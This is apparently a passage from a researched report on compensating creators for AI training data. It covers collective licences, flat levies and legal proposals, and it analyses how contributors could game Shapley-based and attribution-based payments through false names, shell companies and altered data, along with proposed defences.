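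CISAC, the international confederation of societies like STIM, describes the attribution provider as a neutral third party in *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, and states that tracing each output makes revenues auditable in real time. With good records, a composer could check that a 4% share of a song's influence led to 4% of its money, but not that the 4% share was measured correctly. Checking the measurement would require the model and the training data, and preferably a second model trained without the composer's works.

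STIM is more cautious than the launch publicity, calling attribution a relatively new and untested method. It initially wants monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology. The pilot may be small enough to test attribution properly. It covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed to take part, according to RouteNote's *Collecting society, STIM launches pioneering AI music licence for creators*, and STIM describes them as limited in number. If the generator is also small, a developer could retrain it without one catalogue at a time and compare the results with Sureel's scores. A good result would be significant because other attribution methods did badly when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested them this way on 22 artists.

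GEMA, the German counterpart of STIM, had introduced a licensing model for generative AI a year earlier. According to GEMA's *Two components*, the scheme is meant to pay music creators when a company trains on their works, when the system generates new songs, and when people later use those songs.

### Other companies that pay by attribution

Musical AI sells a service much like Sureel's that estimates how much each licensed track influenced a generated one. Bria trains image generators on licensed pictures and uses its own attribution model to divide payments among the owners when customers generate images. Because Bria both calculates the scores and owes the money, a photographer has more reason to want an outside check than a composer whose scores come from a third party.

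ProRata pays publishers for retrieval rather than for training. Its search engine, Gist, writes answers from licensed articles, estimates how much each article contributed to an answer, and shares half the revenue with publishers. These payments are much easier to check than payments based on a training score, because a reader can open the cited article and see whether the claim is there.

Sony researchers have tested an attribution method for music generators based on unlearning. They adjust a trained model until it becomes worse at producing a particular song, then give the highest scores to the training tracks that the model has also become worse at predicting. The method needs only a short adjustment for each song instead of a new training run, but it measures what a finished model loses, which may differ from what the model would have lacked if it had not been trained on those tracks.

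### Stock photographs and pirated books

The stock-image companies pay contributors for AI training without claiming to measure influence. Shutterstock set up a contributor fund in 2022 and promised photographers a share of what AI companies paid for its datasets, in proportion to how much of their content the datasets contained. Adobe paid its first bonus for Firefly, its image generator, in 2023. The amount depended on how many approved pictures a contributor had in Adobe's stock library and how many licences those pictures had generated over the previous year.

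Photographers can count their own pictures and sales, so they can check much of the calculation, but not the total amount being shared out. Neither rule pays extra for a picture because it is unusual.

The largest payout so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of Claude over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A US federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, according to Mallesons' *Why are there no copyright class actions*. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books, which comes to about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, regardless of how well known the book is.

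Anthropic paid $3,000 per book because of how it got the books, so that figure is not the going price for training on a book. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a developer that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would have owed these authors nothing.

In 2026, the US government argued that fair use covers OpenAI's training of language models, according to Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs*. If the courts agree, American developers will have to pay for training data only when they can't lawfully access it for free, unless Congress passes a new law.

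### India's mandatory licence

The most detailed plan for such a law is *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). It would let developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. In return, once an AI system earned money, its developer would pay a fixed percentage of the system's worldwide gross revenue every year. Developers would also owe royalties on commercial systems they had already trained.

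A government committee of officials and experts, with one member each for rightsholders and developers, would set the percentage and review it every three years. DPIIT doesn't suggest a figure, but it cites as one precedent an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

DPIIT considered paying by contribution and rejected it. It cites the Shapley royalties proposed by Wang, Deng and colleagues, but objects that the Shapley value may not capture the complex interactions inside a neural network, and that valuing each work could be speculative and lead to disputes. It also quotes three American law professors who thought nobody had shown that any attribution technique works on complex generative models. Their claim is now too broad, given MAGIC's results on a 2-billion-parameter model, but it still fairly describes the evidence on large commercial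 models.

A flat rate sets how much the developer pays but not how the money is divided. A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to one organisation for each type of work, such as music or books, using the developers' own summaries of their training data. According to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, these organisations would pay creators who had registered their works, either pro rata or based on traffic, awards and licensing history. Money for fields with no such organisation would go into a welfare fund.

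Traffic and awards measure a work's popularity, which is easier to look up than its influence on training. The only good grammar book for a little-spoken language may have few readers and no awards, yet supply much of what a model can learn about that language. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* criticises the plan's high, medium and low value categories as subjective. It also predicts that owners will challenge the royalty rates in court, arguing that they could have earned more in a free market.

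India has not adopted the plan. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception from which owners could opt out. The Delhi High Court also differed with DPIIT in a case about ChatGPT. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. DPIIT's single licence is meant to remove that difficulty, but developers would still have to pay the royalty. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that by October the committee had fallen silent and the paper was still not ready.

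### A European fund

In 2026 Mistral, a French AI developer, called for a European content levy. The policy organisation Open Future, which consulted Mistral among others, published a more detailed proposal that November, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). Any company that sells access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund, regardless of where it trained the model. Owners of publicly available works would lose their current right under EU law to opt them out of commercial data mining.

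Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed part for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future does not specify the size of the shares or exactly which open models would be exempt.

Under the plan, what a developer owes can be calculated without attribution. The collecting societies would still need a rule for dividing their share, and could in principle use attribution scores if those ever became reliable.

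The two plans differ in whose work they pay for. India's would pay registered rightsholders, and Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that it leaves out the wider stock of shared information. Wikipedia's volunteers give their writing away under a free licence, so a scheme that pays owners would do little for them. Open Future's plan would pay for the upkeep of such projects regardless of who owns each sentence.

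The plans also differ in which revenue they count. If twenty countries copied India and each took 2% of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 40% of it. A levy on sales within the EU avoids this problem.

A contract can create something like a levy without a new law. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a language model from licensed data, has in effect done this, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. But large commercial developers would not join such a scheme voluntarily, and they earn most of the revenue that would make it worth running.

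### Compensation for lost profits

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed paying creators for the harm AI causes them, regardless of what their work contributed. His proposal appears in several places, including an October 2026 essay called "Permission to Learn". Developers could train on any work without permission, and creators whose business suffered could then claim compensation. In an earlier version from the Rotman School of Management, the claim would equal the profits the creator would have made had the AI not existed, minus the profits they make now. In the 2026 version, only losses above some threshold would count.

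Suppose the threshold is $10,000. A novelist who would have earned $50,000 without AI and now earns $30,000 could claim $20,000. Another who has lost $9,000 would get nothing.

Neither needs an attribution score. The first novelist's leave-one-out score could be close to zero despite her $20,000 loss, because a model trained only on other people's novels would probably take just as many of her readers. Several of Gans's own books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers used for training, and he points out that he can't tell from this what they contributed to a model or whether he lost a sale to one.

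The difficulty is then estimating a different counterfactual, which is what the novelist would have sold without the chatbots. Her sales may have fallen because her last book was poor or because readers had lost interest in her genre. If customers use five chatbots, a court would also have to decide how much of the loss each developer owes.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a world where developers and copyright owners can't bargain because there are too many works. In that case, paying creators after the fact can leave society better off on average than either full copyright or none, because developers get their data and creators still expect to be fully compensated.

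Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, finds Gans's aim persuasive but doubts that creators would get paid. In Gans's model, everyone learns each creator's loss after the AI is launched, and the developer has to pay it in full. Real claimants would need experts to prove their losses. If proving a $20,000 loss costs $60,000, a novelist won't try, and the developer has no reason to avoid harming her. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed.

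Brinsa also worries that a court could rule at any time that training is fair use, while the compensation would require an act of Congress, which might never pass.

### Australia and other proposals

Australia's government ruled out a broad copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. The technology industry then suggested a central fund to compensate rightsholders for training on their work without permission, according to Stephens in *AI Training and Copyright*. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a version in which the government would issue training permits and run a compensation fund, and could adjust both as the technology changed.

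On 24 November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when companies train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work, which leaves open whether the scheme needs attribution and how to divide the money. The committee also wanted transparency about training data, which almost any payment scheme would need. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

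Four days before the committee reported, a law firm began investigating a class action against several large developers. Bansal points out that the two efforts conflict, because a payment scheme would allow training for a price, while the plaintiffs in a class action would argue that training should not have happened without consent.

In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) call for a new legal right covering the use of works in AI training, with licence fees set by the market. The University of Southampton has proposed a compulsory licence for Britain, with disclosure of training data and a dedicated audit body. This proposal emphasises outside checking more than the others do.

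### Rightsholders and authors

A scheme can divide money accurately among works without paying the people who made them. Authors and musicians often sign their rights over to a publisher or record label, which then receives the licence fee. The creator's share depends on a contract that may be decades old and may not mention AI.

*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 paper by the legal scholar Elena Izyumenko. Supporters of AI licensing in Europe often appeal to creators' human rights. Izyumenko replies that the relevant treaty protects the interests of a work's author, and a label that has bought the copyright is not the author. Stronger copyright could therefore raise the income of publishers, labels and studios without raising creators' pay. She also finds weaknesses in two other proposals, a general AI levy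 for culture and a legal right to payment for each creator.

Better attribution would not ensure that the money reaches creators, because even a perfect Shapley value for a song is the same whether the songwriter or an investment fund owns it. Open Future addresses this by reserving part of the fund for authors and performers and not letting them waive their claim. Otherwise, a publisher with more bargaining power could require a waiver in every contract. The Anthropic settlement instead relied on a default, which for most trade books split the money equally between author and publisher.

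### What flat payments gain and lose

Paying without measurement is attractive mainly because it can start now. A collecting society needs a list of works and a way to reach their owners, and it often has both already. The developer knows what percentage of revenue it will owe, and a start-up with no revenue owes nothing. Contributors can see why they received the amount they did.

Flat payments can also reach people whom voluntary deals leave out. Open Future observes that licensing happens mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. Voluntary licensing could leave less commercially visible works unlicensed, according to a study for the European Parliament that DPIIT cites.

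A scheme that reaches small creators may still pay them little. DPIIT estimates that the internet may contain works by a billion copyright owners. At a rate of 2%, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million, or 20 cents per owner. Actual payments would be larger because only registered creators would collect under India's plan, but the small contributors the plan is supposed to help are the least likely to register.

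Anyone designing a flat scheme also has to choose what to count. Suppose each of the two medical publishers has 500 textbooks of 200,000 words, and the car-repair forum has 9,000 posts of 100 words. The table shows how $1,000 would be divided among them.

| Rule | Publisher A | Publisher B | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per item | $50 | $50 | $900 |
| Equal amount per word | $498 | $498 | $4 |
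| Equal amount per contributor | $333 | $333 | $333 |
| Shapley value | $344 | $344 | $313 |

The first three rules don't require training a second model, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the forum's pay ranges from $4 to $900 depending on the rule. Paying each contributor equally comes close to the Shapley value here only because the three contributors happen to have similar values. If the forum's text had taught the model nothing about medicine or cars, the forum would still have received $333 under equal payment.

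The strongest argument against flat payment is that it takes money from people whose data is scarce and useful and gives it to people whose data is neither. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*, which opposes any payment for training, argues that payments would have to follow each work's share of the training material because nobody can determine which works produced a given output. Such a rule would reward people for the quantity of their data.

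An equal split underpays distinctive musicians by an unknown amount. For now, scores as noisy as those in the 22-artist test would often fail to correct this. A royalty based on them might underpay these musicians even more, and would cost more to run. The case for paying by measured contribution is stronger with a few large archives, where retraining without each one may be affordable and the effects are large enough to distinguish from noise.

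Owners of distinctive work may earn more by negotiating, if the law lets them. Open Future's plan excludes paywalled content from the fund, so a specialist medical publisher could keep its textbooks behind a paywall and ask for whatever they are worth to a developer. Under India's plan, the publisher could still charge for access, but it would have no right to stop a developer that had paid for lawful access from training on everything it could read.

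## Splitting identities and copying data

The axioms behind the Shapley value constrain how payment is divided among the contributors on the developer's list, but not who gets on the list. A contributor who opens a second account is counted as two contributors and paid for both. Economists call this false-name manipulation when it raises the contributor's total payment. Long before anyone proposed paying for training data, they knew of it from auctions, where one bidder can profit by bidding under several names.

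### Copies under a second name

In the earlier example, A and B hold identical data worth $60, C holds different data that always adds $30, and each receives $30 under the Shapley value. If A submits a second copy of its data under another name, three accounts hold the same data and each gets $20. A now collects $40 without contributing anything new, and B's pay falls to $20.

This works because only the first copy to join earns anything. A came first in half of the joining orders when it held one of two copies, and it comes first in two-thirds now that it holds two of three. A third name would raise A's total to $45 and a fourth to $48. As A adds more names, its total approaches $60, which is what its data would earn if B didn't exist.

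B can retaliate by also using two names. Both providers are then back at $30 each, but the developer has five accounts to value instead of three, and an exact calculation needs 32 sets of accounts instead of 8. C has no reason to do the same. Its data adds $30 whatever else the developer has, so a second copy would only divide that $30 between two accounts.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that replication (submitting copies to collect more payment) never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value under two assumptions. The first is that data adds less to a larger set, and the second is that an exact copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. Each further copy brings a smaller gain, and the total approaches what the data would be worth alone. The researchers also trained classifiers on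 forest records and two collections of photographs, with three to five honest sellers and one copier. In every test, the copier's share of the payments grew with the number of copies.

The developer may have little reason to stop this. Shapley payments add up to the same total however many accounts there are, so A's extra $10 comes from B. The developer could even benefit if it counts itself as a player in the game, as Wang, Deng and colleagues suggested. A and B would then get $10 each of the $60, and the developer would keep $40. If A adds a second copy, A still gets $10 in total, but B's payment falls to $5 and the developer's share rises to $45.

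### Splitting data that is useless in pieces

A contributor can also gain by splitting its data between two names, without copying any of it. Suppose that in the earlier example a hospital owns the X-rays and a radiologist owns the diagnoses. The two datasets are worth $90,000 together and nothing apart, so each owner's Shapley value is $45,000. The hospital then submits the image files under one name and the key that matches images to patients under another. The model needs all three pieces, so each earns $30,000. The hospital's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the radiologist loses $15,000.

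Burnat and Davidson give the general formula. If n contributors hold data that is useless unless all of them take part, each gets 1/n of the money. When one of them splits into k names, there are n + k − 1 names in total and the splitter owns k of them. Its pay is multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1)

For the hospital, this multiplier is 4/3. With ten contributors, a two-way split multiplies the splitter's pay by 1.82 and a five-way split by 3.57. When n is very large, the multiplier is close to k, so each false name adds nearly as much pay as a real one.

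Few datasets depend on each other so completely, but milder cases could occur. For example, a contributor might own a collection of sentences and their translations, and submit each language separately.

### An impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson use an example like the hospital's to prove that no payment rule can, for every possible utility function, both pay each account exactly its Shapley value and prevent owners from gaining by replacing one account with several. This is true even if the utility can only be 0 or 1 and never falls when someone adds data. In their example, a rule that pays Shapley values has to pay the owner 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, so the owner gains by splitting.

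The theorem applies only to Shapley values calculated over accounts, so a developer could still calculate them over verified owners or over groups of similar data. It doesn't cover other semivalues, some of which don't reward this particular split. It also shows only that some splits are profitable. If everyone's data added a fixed amount regardless of what else the developer had, as C's does, nobody would gain from a second name. Finally, the theorem assumes new names cost nothing.

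### The Banzhaf value and rescaling

The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, so any other account is absent from half of them. When A submits two copies, each copy earns credit only in sets that don't contain the other. Each therefore earns half as much as A's single copy did, and A's total stays the same. The hospital's two pieces each earn credit only when the other is present, which is also true in half of the sets, so the hospital's total doesn't change either. An owner who uses three names earns a quarter of the original amount under each, or three quarters in total.

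Splitting one identity into two never changes the owner's total Banzhaf value. The mathematician Ehud Lehrer made this property one of the axioms that define the Banzhaf value. However, if a developer rescales Banzhaf values so that payments add up to the full budget, splitting can again change the owner's total pay. The table shows A's total pay and the hospital's total pay under each rule.

| Owner and number of names | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Rescaled Banzhaf |
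|---|---|---|---|
| A, one | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| A, two | $40 | $30 | $36 |
| A, three | $45 | $22.50 | $33.75 |
| Hospital, one | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Hospital, two | $60,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Hospital, three | $67,500 | $33,750 | $67,500 |

In the hospital's case, rescaling completely undoes the protection. When A adds a second copy, A's total raw value stays at $30 but B's falls from $30 to $15, so A's share of the total rises. Rescaling doesn't always have this effect. Han and colleagues measured the copier's pay as a percentage of all payments, and the Banzhaf value still resisted copying on their three datasets. That may be because no honest seller in those tests started with an exact copy of the copier's data.

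Under raw Banzhaf values, A can halve B's pay without lowering its own, which might appeal to a competitor. These values also don't deter people from copying others' data, as Lee and colleagues point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. If C submitted a copy of A's data under a second name, C's total would rise from $30 to $45, while A and B would each drop to $15.

Han and colleagues propose another rule, the Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to small sets, where a copier gains most. Under this rule, A gains nothing from a second copy, but the rule pays out only $65 of the $90 even when everyone is honest.

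### A market that penalises similar data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a complete market with copying in mind. The sellers might be shops offering minute-by-minute counts of their visitors. A buyer, such as a logistics company, brings a forecasting problem and bids an amount for each unit of accuracy gained. The market trains a model on the sellers' data, charges the buyer for the improvement and divides the revenue among the sellers. Buyers never see the data, so they can't resell it.

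To discourage copying, the market multiplies each seller's Shapley value by a penalty:

payment = Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when λ is the natural logarithm of 2, sellers can't earn more by copying their own data, apart from a small estimation error. At that setting, each exact duplicate on the market halves a dataset's payment.

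In the example, A and B would get $15 each instead of $30, because each has one duplicate. If A added a second copy, its total would fall to $10, so it would have no reason to add one. But $30 of the $90 goes unpaid even when everyone is honest. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the money and make copying unprofitable. This is because there is no way to tell whether three identical datasets belong to three sellers or two.

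The guarantee covers only sellers who copy their own data. C could submit a copy of A's data and collect $5 for it, while the payments to A and B would fall from $15 to $5 each. The penalty can also sharply cut payments to honest sellers whose data resembles other people's. A song with a similarity of 0.5 to each of 20 other songs would keep about a thousandth of its Shapley value, even if no one had copied anything.

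Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) call the penalty a heuristic in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. They study a different kind of market, in which every participant must both buy and sell.

### Shell companies

A publisher could split its data without fake accounts by dividing its archive among subsidiaries. Lee and colleagues call this a shell-company attack. It exploits the usual way of valuing large collections, which treats each owner as one player regardless of how much data it has.

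Suppose A owns two similar archives and B owns one. A developer gets $120 of value from the first archive it acquires, another $60 from the second and another $30 from the third. If A enters both archives under one name, A's Shapley value is $135 and B's is $75. If A enters them separately, the three archives are interchangeable and each earns $70, so A gets $140 and B gets $70.

Splitting pays here because the added value falls by less each time, first by $60 and then by $30. If the archives added $120, $80 and $40, the fall would be constant, and A would get $160 with either one name or two. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total if, for every number of items s,

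U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the average utility of s items drawn at random from the same source. A model's performance usually improves quickly at first and then levels off gradually, which is the shape this condition describes. Splitting would therefore probably pay in many real markets, though the gain may be as small as A's $5.

Their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, calculates the Shapley value of each item and pays each owner the sum for their items. A gets $140 for its two archives however many companies it sets up. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and also keeps a group's value the same when other owners regroup their data. The rule pays all owners as if they had already split their data as far as possible, so A still gets the extra $5, but no one can gain by splitting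 further.

They tested this with a version of the earlier logo experiment on the Shapley Royalty Share, using 30 pictures from each of four brands. Then they split Google's pictures into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, as if each brand had set up a second company. The two brands' shares rose substantially although the pictures were the same. Google and Sprite now both received more than Vodafone, even for logos generated in Vodafone's name. The shares hardly moved with the faithful version.

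The ordinary method can mislead even when nobody is cheating. Lee and colleagues valued the records of 442 diabetes patients, grouped in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. With the ordinary method, the most valuable age group was young, middle-aged or old depending on the grouping, whereas young patients always ranked first under the faithful values.

This method depends on a fixed definition of an item. In the hospital example, the image files, the key and the diagnoses would count as three items, so the hospital would get two-thirds. The radiologist could then split the diagnoses into two files and get half. The developer would have to define an item itself, for example as one patient's complete record.

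Computation is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues' fast algorithm needs a number of utility calculations roughly proportional to the number of items, while estimating each item separately and adding up the results can take roughly the square of that number. But even with the fast algorithm, a million pictures would require at least about a million training runs if each calculation means training a model. The method also leaves copying profitable, since A's total still rises from $30 to $40 if it duplicates its data item by item.

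### Paying clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson propose the quotient semivalue, which bases pay on clusters of similar data instead of on accounts. Software links any two items that look like copies, using digital fingerprints, similarity scores or licence records. Items connected through a chain of links form a cluster. The developer replaces the copies in each cluster with a standard version, calculates the cluster's Shapley value (or another semivalue), and divides the cluster's pay among the accounts in it.

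The last step is easy to get wrong. A's two copies and B's one would form a single cluster worth $60. If the developer divided this equally among the three accounts, A would get $40 and B $20, as before. Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide a cluster's value by how many distinct items each owner supplied, with a fixed rule for who gets credit when several accounts submit the same item. They prove that false names bring no gain if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and extra names don't increase an owner's share of any cluster.

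They tested the idea in a set of simulated data markets called DataMarket-Gym. Eight contributors each supplied 60 examples to train a simple classifier, and one of them cheated. The table shows the cheater's total pay as a multiple of what that contributor would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Payment rule | Clean three-way split | Copies under extra names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
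| Equal amount per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of each account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of each account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of clusters, linked by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of clusters, ownership known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity removed the gain from copying, and it worked just as well when the cheat added a little random noise to the copies. It did not reduce the gain from splitting data across three accounts with no examples in common, because the software had no basis for linking them. Only the version given each account's owner brought that gain down to 1.

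The first two rows show weaknesses in some flat payment schemes that developers might adopt to avoid measuring contribution. Paying each contributor equally was the easiest rule to exploit, and paying per item rewarded copying about as much as the Shapley value did.

The faithful group value could handle clean splits without ownership information, as long as the items stay fixed. Burnat and Davidson therefore suggest combining the two methods by merging the copies first, valuing each cluster, and then adding up the values of each owner's clusters. Lee and colleagues had called it an open problem to defend against copiers and shell companies at the same time. The combination looks promising in theory, but Burnat and Davidson didn't test it, and clusters with several owners would still need a rule for dividing the money.

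### Merging honest contributors by mistake

Software that links similar items into clusters needs a threshold for how similar they must be. Setting it too high leaves disguised copies in separate clusters, while setting it too low merges the work of people who worked independently.

The right similarity threshold depends on the data. In a test with news articles, a threshold of 0.90 or lower removed the gain from near-copies, but at 0.95 the cheat earned about 1.78 times the honest amount. With film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 worked, and higher and lower ones failed. Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict the safe range from the similarities within a dataset. For a collection of photographs held out to test the method, it predicted that thresholds above 0.78 would work. The cheat earned 1.70 times the honest amount at a threshold of 0.75 and about the honest amount from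 0.80 upwards. However, these near-copies differed from the originals only by small random noise, and a determined cheat could rewrite a text much more thoroughly.

In a test by Burnat and Davidson, wrongly merging accounts did far more damage than missing copies. They started with perfect knowledge of who owned what, then deliberately added errors, and divided each cluster's pay equally among its accounts. Without clustering, the cheat earned 1.71 times the honest amount.

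| Share of links wrongly added or missed | Cheat's multiple, wrong merges only | Cheat's multiple, missed links only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.46 | 1.13 |

With a fifth of unrelated pairs wrongly linked, the defence was already worse than having none. Suppose the software puts an honest photographer in a cluster with a cheat who has three accounts. Dividing the cluster's pay equally gives the cheat three-quarters of it, including most of what the photographer's pictures earned, without the cheat having to copy them.

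Dividing by the number of distinct items reduces the harm. In a separate set of runs with 20% wrong merges, it lowered the cheat's multiple from 1.80 to 1.38. For a clean split, the multiple fell from 1.82 to 0.84, so the cheat would have earned more by staying honest. Ownership of each item was clear in these simulations, but it may be unclear when several real accounts claim the same picture.

### What identity checks would cost

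Similarity checks can't detect a clean split, so the developer needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as company records, licence documents or proof of identity. Burnat and Davidson cite the computer scientist John Douceur, who argued in 2002 that without a trusted authority or some scarce resource, a distributed system can't stop people from creating multiple identities.

A check doesn't have to be perfect to discourage splitting, because it puts a price on each name. In the case where every contributor's data is essential, going from k names to k + 1 adds

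(n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)]

of the total to the splitter's Shapley payment. For the hospital, a second name is worth $15,000, a third $7,500 and a fourth $4,500. If each extra account cost $5,000 to set up and verify, the hospital would stop at three. A fee of more than $15,000 would stop it from splitting at all, but it might also keep out honest contributors whose data is worth less than the fee.

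Checks therefore make most sense for large contributors. A developer that owes a publisher $100,000 can afford to find out who owns its subsidiaries. India's plan for a flat royalty might bring each copyright owner on the internet about 20 cents, and almost any identity check would cost more than that. Small contributors might also object to being identified. Some people publish under a pseudonym to protect themselves, and patients may not want their names attached to medical records. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that contributors lose some privacy when there is better evidence of where data came from.

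Developers need bank or tax details to pay anyone, so they could fairly easily catch two contributor accounts with the same bank details. But they would still miss a contributor who asked a few relatives to register the extra accounts.

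## Altered data, false reports and developers who set the rules

Even with identity checks and similarity software, a contributor can alter its data to get a higher score. Burnat and Davidson point out that once scores determine pay, contributors have reason to tailor their data to the attribution method instead of making it more useful. Contributors who take part in the measurement can also misreport their data or scores. The developer can influence the results too, because it trains the model and usually chooses the scoring method.

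### Why unusual examples score highly

An influence function compares gradients, so an example with a large gradient tends to get a large positive or negative score. The gradient is small when the model already predicts the example well. After ten thousand ordinary restaurant reviews, one more barely changes the model's weights. A review changes them more if the model predicts it badly, which may be because it describes an unfamiliar cuisine or only because its wording is odd.

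Paying more for surprising examples often makes sense, because the model can learn something new from many of them. But a contributor may be able to make an ordinary example look rare to the model without making it more useful. An example with a wrong label would also be surprising, but it would probably make the model worse and earn a negative score.

### Small changes to images and text

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) measured how much a contributor could gain this way. (They are a different team from the Wang, Deng and colleagues who proposed the Shapley Royalty Share.) The paper assumes that the developer collects data in rounds and retrains the model each time, as it might to keep a chatbot up to date.

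In the main image tests, the developer trained its first model on 10,000 images. In the next round, honest contributors added 900 images and a dishonest one added 100, for a total of 11,000. The dishonest contributor had never seen the rest of the training data, the test images or anyone's attribution scores, but it could use the first model as any customer could. It made small changes to genuine images and left their labels correct.

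For each test image, the developer paid equally for the 100 most influential training images, a rule Deng and Ma had proposed for music. The table shows the dishonest contributor's share of all payments. The second row comes from a smaller test, with 30 altered images among about 1,100.

| Training data | Attribution method | Share if honest | Share after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple classifier | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% |
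| Handwritten digits, small collection | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% |

The altered data earned between 185% and 644% of the honest amount. If the developer had $100,000 to share, the contributor in the first row would collect $6,310 instead of $980, and the other contributors would lose the difference. A contributor who knew what kind of data the developer used and how it trained the model, but couldn't query the model, still earned 206% to 456% of the honest amount.

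Wang and colleagues compared these results with random changes of similar size. On the handwritten digits, random changes had almost no effect on pay. On the photographs, they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, so careful targeting may explain only part of the gain there.

The language-model result is the most relevant to chatbots but also the weakest evidence. The experiment used a very small model and altered 20 of 6,274 passages. After the changes, more of the contributor's text reached the top 100 for 39% of the test passages, and less of it did for 15% of them.

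A contributor can plan such changes using last round's model because one contributor's data has little effect on everyone's scores. Wang and colleagues prove that, for influence functions, altering k of n training examples shifts the scores under the retrained model by an amount roughly proportional to k/n. In their main tests, k/n was below 1%. A developer that replaced most of its corpus each round would be harder to exploit, but language model developers usually keep most of their old data.

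The payment rule probably made the gains larger, because an image that moves from 101st place to 100th goes from earning nothing to earning the full amount. The tests also scored single items. A publisher might find it much harder to gain from small changes if its pay depended on how the model changed when retrained without the publisher's whole archive.

### Later work on inflated scores

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that a seller can inflate its memorization scores without knowing the exact scoring method or what the other sellers' data look like. Memorization scores measure how much training on an example improves the model's accuracy on that example. If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph is in its training data and 20% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's score is 0.75.

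This kind of score needs no test set, so nobody can argue about which one to use. But a meaningless picture with an arbitrary label could score close to 1, because no model would guess the label without having seen it in training. On three standard image collections, Do and colleagues raised the scores by altering the pictures.

Their theory suggests that a developer can rule this out only by accepting a less accurate model or by making training stable, so that no single example changes the model much. Stability would also limit how much an honest example can earn, and the developer could then pay the same amount for every example with little loss of accuracy.

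Other work covers federated learning, in which data stay with their owners. Each participant, such as a hospital, trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends a server only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes to make the next version. In the ICML paper *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) had one of ten participants try to raise its contribution score without harming the shared model.

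With ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the participant with the lowest Shapley score raised its share from 5.5% to 16.8% and moved from tenth place to second. The model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 76.8% to 77.6%. In each of nine combinations of dataset and model, the lowest-scoring participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. Participants already near the top gained little.

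Gao and colleagues say accuracy was preserved, which is mostly fair. It rose in three of the nine combinations and fell in six, by at most 4.4 points. One of the increases was seven points, so the participant in that case may have earned some of its extra credit by improving the model.

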